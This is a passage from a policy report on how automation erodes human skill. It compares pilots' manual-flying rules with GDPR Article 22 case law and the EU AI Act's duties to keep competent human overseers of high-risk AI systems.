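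EASA found that European airlines' policies on automation range from requiring its full use at all times except take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. A pilot who changes airlines could therefore go from being encouraged to practise manual flying to being forbidden to do so, without either airline breaking a rule.

EASA's bulletin refers airlines to the FAA's 2022 circular as useful guidance, but EASA is more cautious about practice with passengers on board. It notes that the FAA suggests the possibility of extensive manual flight in normal operations, but says airlines should first carefully assess the conditions under which pilots may practise on commercial flights, then write those conditions into their manuals. EASA encourages airlines to include manual flying in training and, "when feasible", on ordinary flights.

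EASA also wants airlines to use recorded flight data to check whether manual flying leads to more or larger deviations from their pilots' usual precision, and to adjust their policies accordingly. Any loss of precision would be easier to see in this data than the benefit of practice, which appears mainly when something goes wrong.

The bulletin recommends that airlines act on the loss of manual flying skill, but does not require them to. When EASA issued it, the agency judged that the safety concern "does not warrant" a safety directive, which would have been mandatory. So in Europe, as in the United States, the airline decides whether its pilots practise manual flying on ordinary flights.

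### What pilots must actually do

The binding rules on recent experience are much narrower than the guidance. The eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*, in force in July 2026, bars an airline from using a pilot as a required crew member unless she has made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, either in the type of aeroplane she will fly or in an approved simulator. According to EASA, the European rule, FCL.060, requires three take-offs, approaches and landings in 90 days "as a pilot flying" and also accepts a simulator. The period can be extended to 120 days if the pilot flies supervised by an instructor or examiner.

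| Binding rule | What the pilot must do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US recent experience | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days, in the aircraft or a simulator | Any minimum time with the autopilot off |
| European recent experience | Three take-offs, approaches and landings in 90 days as pilot flying, in the aircraft or a simulator | The same |
| European recent experience for cruise relief co-pilots | Three flights in that role in 90 days, or a simulator, training or testing alternative | Any take-off or landing |
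| US training rules | Fly specified manoeuvres by hand | Hand-flying on ordinary flights |

Neither of the first two rules mentions the autopilot. The "pilot flying" is the pilot responsible for the aircraft's path at that moment. The FAA explains that this pilot is always controlling the aeroplane, whether the automatic systems are on or off.

Pilots do some hand-flying on every take-off, because the FAA generally bars them from using the autopilot below 500 feet after take-off unless it has approved a lower height. They usually land by hand too, although some airliners can land automatically, and the US rule does not specify whether an automatic landing counts. A pilot who flies by hand for five minutes on each of three flights meets the requirement with 15 minutes of practice in 90 days.

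The US rule is stricter about regaining recent experience than about keeping it. A pilot who has missed the minimum must make three take-offs and landings under the supervision of a check pilot, who is authorised to assess other pilots. One take-off must include a simulated failure of the most critical engine. One landing must follow an instrument approach in the lowest conditions the airline is approved for, and at least one must end in a full stop. The check pilot can require extra manoeuvres before certifying that the pilot is proficient. A pilot who never lapses does not have to meet these requirements to satisfy the recent-experience rule.

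Training fills some of the gap. A 2013 FAA rule placed more emphasis on manual handling and added training in recovering from stalls and from upsets, in which the aircraft has left its normal range of pitch, bank or speed. The FAA's 2022 circular lists ten kinds of manoeuvre that US airline pilots must fly by hand in training. They include slow flight, recovery from a bounced landing, a take-off and an approach with a simulated engine failure, and whole departures and arrivals. They also include flying without reliable airspeed readings, which most of Casner's pilots had failed to handle.

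The FAA also states that pilots must have the proficiency to fly the aircraft manually at any time, even for an entire flight. This is a requirement to have the skill, which pilots can practise and demonstrate in a simulator, but it may be one origin of the belief that they must regularly fly manually.

The required exercises do not test everything a pilot needs for an unexpected failure. The FAA warns that many hand-flown exercises are well known and repetitive, and may not measure a pilot's skill outside them. It suggests that airlines also try less familiar ones, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out without the flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control. A test that begins with the aircraft already lined up and set for landing checks the pilot's control movements but little of the earlier planning. The FAA finds in accident and incident reports a pattern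 of manual flying errors that stem from weak thinking skills.

A 2013 NASA study, summarised by the DOT Office of Inspector General, supports the warning. Researchers tested pilots on abnormal events, presented both in the scripted way common in airline training and in less predictable ways. They concluded that what pilots learn in training may not carry over well to real flights.

The main gap in practice is therefore ordinary flying without automated help. A pilot can meet every requirement and still go years without hand-flying a real arrival while controllers change her route and she works out when to descend. The mental work of such an arrival also seems to fade fastest without practice.

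### Relief pilots on long flights

Long flights carry extra pilots so that each can rest, but a flight with four pilots still has only one take-off and one landing. The FAA noted in 2013 that this limits some pilots' practice. In 2022 it advised airlines to give these pilots regular hands-on flying experience.

US relief pilots must still complete at least three take-offs and landings. For international relief pilots, restoring their landing record in a simulator "has always been a routine chore", according to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*. A pilot can therefore remain qualified for long periods without landing a real aircraft. The simulator keeps the pilot in practice at landing, but the three simulated landings don't have to include the rest of an arrival.

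Europe has a separate role of cruise relief co-pilot, who takes over the co-pilot's duties only while the aircraft is cruising above about 20,000 feet. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2076* (2024), a pilot in this role can stay current by flying three sectors (flights) as a relief co-pilot within 90 days. The pilot can instead fly three such sectors in a simulator as part of a training session, complete the airline's recurrent training, or complete a proficiency check. The first three of these four options do not require the pilot to take off or land.

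EASA proposed new requirements for relief pilots in *Requirements for relief pilots* (2014), citing the investigation of Air France flight 447, an A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot had disconnected in cruise after the airspeed readings became unreliable, and the two co-pilots lost control while the captain was resting. One respondent to the consultation objected that training organisations could not check and train relief pilots every 90 days, and saw no safety benefit in requiring this. EASA accepted the comment and added more options, as it reports in *CRD 2014-25*.

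Counting flights in cruise has the same weakness as counting a reactor operator's quiet shifts. The autopilot normally flies the aircraft in cruise, so three uneventful flights give the relief co-pilot practice at monitoring but none at taking over. It makes some sense not to require landings from a pilot whose job does not include them, and more landings would not prepare her for a failure like the one on flight 447. For that she needs to practise flying by hand at high altitude with faulty instruments, which is only sensible in a simulator.

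### Whether airlines followed the advice

In July 2013, six months after the first FAA alert, an Asiana Airlines flight crashed short of the runway in San Francisco after its crew let the airspeed fall too low. At the request of two members of Congress, the Transportation Department's inspector general examined the FAA's oversight between March 2014 and November 2015. The inspector general found that the FAA had never determined whether its alert had led airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand.

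The auditors visited nine airlines, chosen at random from 81. Two of the airlines discouraged their pilots from flying by hand in normal conditions. One of the two told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. As written, this policy resembled the FAA's advice, but the airline's senior managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. Encouraging manual flying only under certain conditions can therefore amount to a ban in practice if those conditions almost never occur.

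Only two of the nine airlines analysed data on how often their pilots used the autopilot, so most could not have known how much manual flying practice their pilots got. Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90 percent of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots had to spend on manual flying. One pilot who conducted official evaluations said that most pilots switched on the autopilot as soon as they could during a test, to reduce the risk of mistakes.

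Asking pilots how much they fly by hand may not supply the missing information. The auditors cite a 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study of 30 experienced US airline pilots, 80 percent of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. When the pilots had to fly with basic instruments, their average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, below the FAA standard of 4. They may have overstated how much they practised, or they may have practised with aids that were unavailable in the test.

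The audit recommended that the FAA develop standards to judge whether pilots get enough training to maintain their manual skills. The FAA agreed but cited the training rule it had already issued in 2013. The inspector general replied that the FAA had not shown how it knew the new exercises would be sufficient, and left the recommendation open. Nine airlines are too few to estimate reliably how common any of these policies were, and the audit came before the more detailed advice of 2017 and 2022.

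Later figures show how much pilots fly by hand, but not whether the guidance changed this. The average of under five minutes in RASG-PA's 2024 advisory comes from three unnamed airlines, with no earlier figure for comparison. The advisory also reports a survey by the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, which received 5,650 responses from pilots. In Latin America and the Caribbean, 62 percent said their airline did not allow and support manual flying without limitations, and in answer to a separate question, 70 percent said their airline allowed and supported it within specific limits. Only 14 percent reported recent manual flying in climb and descent, where the FAA would like more of it.

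Some pilots may avoid practising manual flying because they fear punishment. Airlines monitor flight data for unusual deviations, and a pilot who flies by hand is likely to be less precise than the autopilot. RASG-PA therefore recommends that airlines counter this fear and tolerate more variation from pilots who are practising. This complicates EASA's advice to watch the same data for signs that manual flying is making flights less precise, because pilots who think every deviation will count against them have a reason to leave the autopilot on.

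The same data could supply the evidence that the FAA says a quota would need. An airline could record how much each pilot flies by hand, and with which aids, and compare that with how well the pilot later handles an unfamiliar failure in a simulator. Like a hospital, it would learn more by randomly assigning different amounts of practice. Much of that practice could take place in the simulator, so that captains remained free to use the autopilot whenever a real flight called for it.

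## The GDPR limit on decisions made solely by machine

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, limits the decisions an organisation may make about a person without human involvement. It gives a right to the people affected by those decisions, whereas pilots, reactor operators and mammogram readers must meet their practice quotas whether or not anyone complains. Article 22 covers most organisations that make decisions about individuals, including lenders, employers and welfare offices, so it reaches far more workplaces than the quotas do. But it does not specify a number of cases, hours or staff.

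### How Article 22 works

Article 22 applies when an organisation makes a decision about someone based solely on automated processing, and the decision has a legal effect on that person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Ending a welfare benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble also gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without any human intervention. Recommending a film would not normally be significant enough.

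An organisation may still automate such a decision completely under one of three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the automation, that law must provide the safeguards. The GDPR's preamble lists human intervention among them, as Verfassungsblog notes. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

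A lender can therefore comply either by having a person take a real part in every decision, in which case Article 22 does not apply, or by automating every decision under an exception and keeping someone available for applicants who ask for human intervention. The second option needs far less human work.

### The regulators' test of meaningful involvement

The EU's national data protection regulators explained what counts as human involvement under Article 22 in their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018), which their successor body, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), has endorsed. Under the guidelines, human oversight must be more than a token gesture. The person must have the "authority and competence to change the decision" and must consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the machine's output without any real influence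 on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated, so a lender could not escape Article 22 by paying someone to click "approve".

The guidelines set a similar standard for the human intervention that people can request under an exception. The reviewer must be able to change the decision and must thoroughly assess all relevant data, including anything new that the person provides.

Competence is the part of this test that matters most for oversight capacity. A loan officer with authority to overrule the software would fail the test if she no longer knew how to judge a loan. In principle, then, a lender has to keep its reviewers competent for as long as it relies on them. But the guidelines do not explain how to measure competence, and they require neither practice nor the kind of periodic examination that reactor operators must pass.

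### A credit score that counts as a decision

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided how Article 22 applies when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a lender had turned the applicant down. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA explained its method in broad terms but treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decision, because the lender decided whether to grant the loan.

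The court disagreed (case C-634/21) and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice reasoned that treating only the lender's final step as the decision would leave a gap in protection. The agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not, because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

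The judgment also settled that Article 22 protects people whether or not they invoke it. The court read the article as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation that makes a decision covered by it without a valid exception breaks the law even if nobody objects.

This makes it harder to rely on a person who merely passes on the machine's result. For its loan officers' involvement to count, a lender needs them to weigh other evidence and sometimes depart from the score, which also gives them practice at judging loans. But the court did not specify how often a lender may follow scores before it counts as drawing strongly on them. A good loan officer will usually agree with a good score, so a high rate of agreement does not by itself show that the officer has stopped thinking.

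In February 2025, the court added a duty to explain (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

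The ruling gives companies a reason to employ people who understand their scoring systems well enough to explain them. That understanding is part of oversight capacity, but someone who can explain how a score works may still be unable to judge a borrower without one.

### Uber's risk team

The most direct test of a claimed human review was a case in Amsterdam, where Uber has its international headquarters. Four drivers from Britain and Portugal who had lost access to the app after Uber accused them of fraud argued that a machine had in effect dismissed them. Uber replied that its software only flagged suspicious activity, that employees in a specialist risk team then investigated, and that at least two of them had to agree before Uber closed an account.

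The Amsterdam District Court accepted this account in 2021, but the Court of Appeal reversed that finding in April 2023 because Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was much more than purely symbolic. The appeal court ordered Uber to give the drivers information about how it had reached the decisions. In October 2023, the District Court found that Uber had not fully complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

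The lower court relied on Uber's description of its review process, while the appeal court required Uber to prove that the same process had substance. If other courts follow the appeal court, a company will need evidence of what its reviewers did in particular cases, and a written procedure will not be enough. This could discourage nominal review, which satisfies the form of a rule but could not be expected to change a wrong outcome.

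The case also shows how rarely such evidence becomes public. The drivers, supported by a trade union, had to sue, and they won only on appeal. Nobody had routinely inspected Uber's review process, whereas inspectors check mammography clinics' records every year.

### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting the first two paragraphs of Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package intended to simplify EU digital law. The proposed wording, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that organisations may make such decisions, but only under one of the same three exceptions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

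The more important change concerned contracts. Under the regulators' guidelines, a fully automated decision is not "necessary" for a contract if the organisation could achieve the same goal by effective means that intrude less on privacy, so a lender may have to explain why its staff could not decide. The Commission's wording would allow full automation under the contract exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". Under the proposed preamble, a lender with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive, but would not have to compare them with a human decision.

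The proposal has since gone through several versions:

| Date | What happened to the change |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes the new wording |
| February 2026 | A first compromise among member states drops it |
| April 2026 | A second compromise keeps the existing prohibition but puts the looser reading of "necessary" in the preamble |
| May 2026 | A further compromise keeps that approach |
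| October 2026 | Member states agree their negotiating position on the whole package |

EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) welcomed the February deletion, but it did not last. The Council of the EU's note accompanying the April text, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), explains that several governments had asked to preserve the prohibition, and that the preamble would make the contract exception easier to apply. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) criticised the May version from the opposite side to EDRi. He considered the clarification about contracts the Commission's most useful change to Article 22, and regretted that it would appear only in the preamble, which can guide interpretation but is not binding in the way an article is. He also objected that the text leaves the EDPB to specify criteria for these decisions, though the GDPR already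 gives it a similar task.

Ambassadors agreed the member states' position on 21 October 2026, two weeks after an earlier attempt failed (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The main disputes over the summer and autumn were about trade secrets, cookies and security incident reporting, so the May approach to Article 22 has probably carried over. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*).

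None of this is law yet, so the existing Article 22 remains in force. The European Parliament must adopt its own position before the two sides can negotiate, and Rudl reported in October that Parliament expected to do so in February 2027. That date may slip. According to *Digital Omnibus*, a December article from Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, talks in Parliament have paused because of a split within its largest group. EU leaders will almost certainly miss their target of agreeing the package by the end of 2026.

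The dispute over "necessary" matters for oversight capacity because the current test gets weaker as human skill declines. While a lender still employs good underwriters (the staff who decide on loans), an applicant can argue that automation is unnecessary because those underwriters could decide. Ten years after the last of them has left, the lender can truthfully reply that nobody on its staff is able to. A rule meant to conserve human skill should restrict automation more tightly as that skill becomes scarce, just as catch limits tighten when fish become scarce. The current test instead restricts automation less, although it does give human capacity some legal weight. Under the Commission's wording, the existence of capable underwriters would no longer count against automation.

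### The British alternative

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules allow organisations to make significant decisions solely by machine without first qualifying for an exception, provided that they tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tight restrictions remain for decisions based on sensitive data.

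| | Current EU law | Commission's 2025 proposal | UK law under the 2025 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Full automation prohibited, with three exceptions | Full automation allowed only under the same three exceptions | Full automation generally allowed, except with sensitive data |
| Can a lender use it if staff could decide instead? | Doubtful under the contract exception | Yes, if the decision is necessary for the contract | Yes |
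| Human review on request | Yes, under the contract and consent exceptions | The same | Yes |

The Act also writes into statute that a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict things about someone. Ministers can make regulations specifying what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. They might use this power to rule out reviews by people who have had no recent practice, but the Act does not require them to.

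Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had already said in its *Guidance on AI and data protection* that reviewers should weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation and consider all the available data and other relevant factors. They need the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output, the regulator may treat the decisions as solely automated.

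The last point gives employers a reason to monitor how often reviewers disagree with the machine, and why, though the reason is weaker than it would be in the EU. If a British lender's review turns out to be nominal, the lender was usually still free to automate the decision and has only failed to supply the safeguards, whereas an EU lender in the same position without a valid exception has made a decision that the law forbids.

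### Article 22 as a conservation rule

Much of Article 22's structure is poorly suited to preserving skill, which it was not designed to do. It protects the person affected by a decision, so a lender complies by treating each applicant properly, whatever happens to its staff over the years. It also applies to each decision separately. A regulator can examine whether a reviewer considered the relevant data in a particular case, but has no obvious ground for objecting to a lender cutting its reviewers from twenty to one over five years.

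Where no exception applies, the article seems very demanding because it requires a human to take a meaningful part in every significant decision, which is far more than any practice quota requires. But the reviewer can see the machine's recommendation every time, so the share of decisions made unassisted can be zero, as it is for a physician who reads all her mammograms with the software on. The guidelines require the reviewer to consider the evidence, but not to form a view of it before seeing the recommendation.

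In its favour, Article 22 creates demand for people who can review decisions. Without it, a company that automated everything might dismiss its last underwriter, but the article means it needs someone competent to change a refusal. The SCHUFA judgment extends this demand to credit agencies, and the Uber judgment makes it riskier to use unqualified reviewers. Lenders that rely on applicants' consent to automation may need even more staff, because the GDPR requires consent to be freely given. That is hard to show unless applicants who refuse automation can have a person decide their loans instead.

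How much competence this sustains depends on how many cases reach a person, and how they get there.

### A lender with 100,000 applications

Suppose a lender receives 100,000 loan applications a year. It used to employ 50 underwriters, who each decided 2,000 applications a year and spent 48 minutes on each one. Software now makes all the decisions under the contract exception, and 300 applicants a year ask for human review. All the numbers in this example are invented.

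If each review takes two hours, including a conversation with the applicant and a written reply, the reviews take 600 hours a year. The lender therefore needs less than half the time of one full-time employee, who works about 1,600 hours a year. The table compares this with other ways of handling the same applications.

| How the lender handles applications | Human work per year | Full-time staff |
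|---|---|---|
| Underwriters decide all of them, at 48 minutes each | 80,000 hours | 50 |
| Staff approve the software's recommendations, at 2 minutes each | 3,333 hours | About 2 |
| The software decides unless applicants refuse consent, and 5 percent do | 4,000 hours, before any reviews | 2.5 |
| The software decides, and staff review 300 cases on request | 600 hours | 0.4 |

Staff who spent two minutes approving each application would probably fail the regulators' test, since they could hardly consider all the relevant data. The lender would also have to pay for five times as many hours as under the contract exception. The contract exception is therefore the lender's cheapest option, and it gives people the least practice.

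The hours show how many reviewers the lender would pay for, but not whether they would stay competent. If one person did all 300 reviews, she would handle 15 percent of an underwriter's old caseload. In the simpler version of the skill model described earlier, her competence would settle at about 0.43. To hold it at 0.7, she would need about 930 cases a year. In the version where people also need competent colleagues to learn from, her skill would eventually disappear.

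That may be too pessimistic, because contested cases are harder than ordinary ones and the reviewer spends longer on them. If she learned as much from each review as from three ordinary applications, 300 reviews would equal 900 applications, and her competence would settle at 0.69. The rule would then sustain about one competent reviewer where there used to be 50 underwriters. Under the less generous assumption, it would sustain none.

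Relying on one reviewer is risky because nobody can check her work or take over when she is ill, and nobody is learning to replace her. If the lender split the reviews among three people, each would do 100 a year, and their competence would settle at 0.43 even with the generous weighting. Several lenders could instead send their requests to one specialist firm, which would have enough cases to keep a team in practice. That would preserve more skill in society, but each lender would then depend on outsiders to notice that its own system had gone wrong.

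The cases are also a poor sample of the software's mistakes. Suppose it refuses 30,000 applicants and is wrong about 5 percent of them, or 1,500. Even if every request came from someone wrongly refused, the reviewer would see only a fifth of these mistakes. She would see none of the loans the software should have refused, because people who get a loan do not ask for a review. Like the Michigan fraud officer, she would practise catching only one kind of error.

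She would also get feedback only on the refusals she overturns. The lender finds out over the following years whether those borrowers repay, but nobody learns whether the applicants whose refusals she upheld would have repaid. She could gradually become too strict without her record showing it.

More requests would help maintain the reviewer's skill, but their number depends on things that have little to do with skill, such as how clearly the lender tells people about their right and how easy that right is to use. A lender could reduce requests by making the form harder to find, which would harm applicants and weaken the reviewer's skill.

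Having people decide a small fixed share of cases would do more for competence than the right to a review. If underwriters decided a random 2 percent of applications without seeing the software's result, they would handle 2,000 cases a year, enough to keep two people above 0.7 in the simpler model. Those cases would include good and bad applicants in their usual proportions, and comparing the underwriters' decisions with the software's would help the lender find errors that no applicant had reported. The work would take another 1,600 hours a year, and Article 22 does not require the lender to pay the full-time salary this would add.

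## The duty of effective oversight in the EU AI Act

From December 2027, a lender that uses AI to score loan applicants in the EU will also have to assign competent people to oversee the system, whether or not any applicant asks for a review. This duty comes from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The duty gives employers a more direct reason than Article 22 does to keep capable staff, because a lender with nobody competent to oversee its system would break the law by using it. But the Act does not specify how overseers should stay competent.

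### Which systems the duty covers

The oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under EU product law, as many medical devices do. It is also generally high-risk if its maker intends it for one of the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as hiring, education, credit scoring or asylum. The Commission has estimated that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, as Laux and Ruschemeier report in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025).

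The law firm Arthur Cox explains that under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) and their companion documents, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose. Human involvement does matter under the GDPR, where Article 22 does not apply to decisions in which a person takes a meaningful part.

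One exception does depend on what people do. A provider can decide that a system for a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk and meets one of several conditions. One condition covers systems that are not meant to replace or influence an assessment a person has already completed, unless a person properly reviews the result. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise this exception because people may over-rely on a system that only supports them, and because providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify. But the exception may help preserve skill, because it favours systems that check a person's finished work, and people who finish their work before seeing the system's output get unassisted practice.

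### What providers must build

The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it throughout its use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, and the measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

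Under Article 14(4), the provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
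- intervene in its operation, or stop it safely with a "stop" button or something similar

A provider can supply only part of what these abilities require. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, describes a case in a non-binding guide to Article 14 in which a faulty sensor misreads a patient's blood, an AI system proposes the wrong dose of insulin, and no doctor checks it. The provider can display the blood readings and let a doctor change the dose, but it cannot give the doctor the experience to recognise that the dose is wrong for this patient.

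Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people from a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great harm.

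This is the only part of Article 14 that specifies a number of people. It ensures that a deployer covered by the rule has at least two competent people available, but does not specify how often they must practise. These people also see only the matches the system proposes, so they get no practice at finding people it has missed.

### What deployers must do

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". This duty covers matters that a provider cannot control, such as whom the deployer appoints, how much work it gives them and whether managers let them overrule the system. The job-centre advisers in Poland whose managers forbade them to override a program would have lacked the required authority.

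Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, expects a planned European standard to cover what these instructions should say about overseers' competence (*Human oversight for high-risk AI systems*, 2026). A provider could therefore introduce a practice quota by instructing hospitals to have each radiologist read 20 scans a month with the system off. But the Act does not require this, and a company that sells its product as a way to save time has little reason to tell customers to work without it.

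### The changes of July 2026

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days before that date and postponed them. It did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it altered several related rules.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring | Apply from 2 August 2026 | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
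| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Apply from 2 August 2027 | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
| AI literacy of staff (Article 4) | Organisations must ensure a sufficient level | Organisations must take measures to support its development |
| AI in machinery | The AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly | Machinery law will take over the design requirements |

According to the regulation's preamble, technical standards, guidance and national supervisory authorities were all late, and keeping the original date would have made compliance much more expensive. This is a better reason for delaying Article 14 than for delaying Article 26(2). A manufacturer designing an override function needs to know what the standard will require, but a hospital doesn't have to wait for a standard to check whether its radiologists still read X-rays well.

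The change to Article 4 affects providers and deployers of all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. The new text adds that they do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". According to the preamble, businesses and others had reported that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation, and data indicated that it added to the burden on smaller firms in particular. The lawmakers thought organisations should make AI literacy a strategic priority regardless of legal duties and penalties. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply.

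One reply is that firms may not prioritize training unless they are required to. Becker's argument implies that employers have little reason to pay for training in a general skill such as understanding AI. A firm could also comply with the new Article 4 by offering a short online course, even if nobody learned from it.

The direct effect on oversight capacity is probably small, though. AI literacy means knowing enough about AI to use it sensibly, which is different from being able to read an X-ray or judge a loan without it. People who oversee high-risk systems must still have the competence that Article 26(2) requires. The change matters more for ordinary AI tools, such as chatbots and coding assistants, because Article 26(2) does not apply to them unless they count as high-risk.

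The change for machinery may matter more, because the people who run automated industrial plants are the workers Bainbridge had in mind when she warned about the loss of skill. The Commission must carry the AI Act's design requirements, including those on human oversight, into machinery law by August 2028. But the list of provisions to carry over omits Article 26, so the maker of an AI-controlled industrial machine will still have to design it for human oversight, while the factory that runs it will have no duty under the AI Act to assign competent overseers. Workplace safety laws may still require training.

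### Whether the texts keep anyone competent

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires overseers to practise without the system or take regular tests. Apart from requiring two people to verify a biometric match, neither article sets a minimum number of trained staff. A deployer could satisfy the wording with one competent overseer and no plan for replacing her.

Lawmakers considered the loss of skill at one stage. An earlier opinion of the European Parliament, which Laux and Ruschemeier quote, warned that when AI takes on more than a supporting role, "humans miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills", and called for oversight based on appropriate training. The final Act's preamble no longer contains this warning, and Article 14 mentions only automation bias.

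The Commission's guidelines could fill the gap. Its May 2026 drafts cover which systems are high-risk, not how people should oversee them. The Commission was already required to issue guidelines on Article 14, and the July regulation added Article 26, which contains the deployer's general duties.

A draft European standard comes closer. The German standards institute, DIN, published its edition as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The third part deals with human oversight, and the headings include the review of oversight assignments, awareness of automation bias, testing for automation bias and training material for overseers. For biometric identification, the headings also include reviewers' competence and independence. No heading mentions unassisted practice, repeated tests of overseers' skill or a minimum number of staff, though a clause under a broader heading could cover any of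 these. DIN describes the draft's main users as organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it may have limited influence on how a hospital trains its staff. DIN's public consultation on the draft closed on 7 October 2026, and the text may still change.

| Text | Status | What comes closest to preserving skill |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | In force | Measures to support AI literacy, with no guaranteed level |
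| Article 14 | Law, but not yet applicable | People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use |
| Article 26(2) | Law, but not yet applicable | Overseers must have the necessary competence and training |
| Draft guidelines of the European Commission | Draft | Nothing specific, since they concern classification |
| Draft standard published by DIN | Draft | Review of assignments, training material and tests for automation bias |
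| Guide from AESIA | Non-binding | A measure called "Awareness. Forced error" |

ISO/IEC's draft *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) is for organisations of all types, including deployers. It sets no requirements, so an organisation could ignore any advice it gives on practice.

### Whether law can regulate automation bias

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. People who oversee AI may also have the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, a tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. Laux and Ruschemeier found almost nothing in the Act's legislative history to explain why Article 14 names only automation bias.

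The Act makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, but the bias arises in the deployer's workplace. Psychologists have linked it to tiredness, workload, training, screen design, the difficulty of the task and whether people are accountable for the result. The provider controls the screen and the instructions but not the length of a radiologist's shift. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that Article 26(2) should be read together with Article 14, so that deployers must also address the causes they control.

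Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider cannot comply with Article 14 just by including a sentence about automation bias in the manual, because the article requires oversight to be effective and a measure that does not work cannot satisfy it. Their interpretation is plausible, but no court has applied Article 14 to a high-risk system, since the duty does not yet apply. A provider could reply that paragraph 4 requires it only to enable overseers to be aware of this bias, and only as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

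The provision could also lead a provider worried about liability to design its system to present its output as doubtful, so that overseers are quicker to reject it. Overseers might then reject sound recommendations, which would harm the deployer and the people affected.

Proving a violation would be difficult. A radiologist who accepts one wrong result may have over-relied on the system, or may have made a mistake she would have made anyway. Showing a bias usually takes many decisions, and re-enacting them as an experiment would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts would mostly have to rely on psychologists who review the working conditions and records. For example, time stamps might show that an overseer approved decisions too quickly to have paid attention to them.

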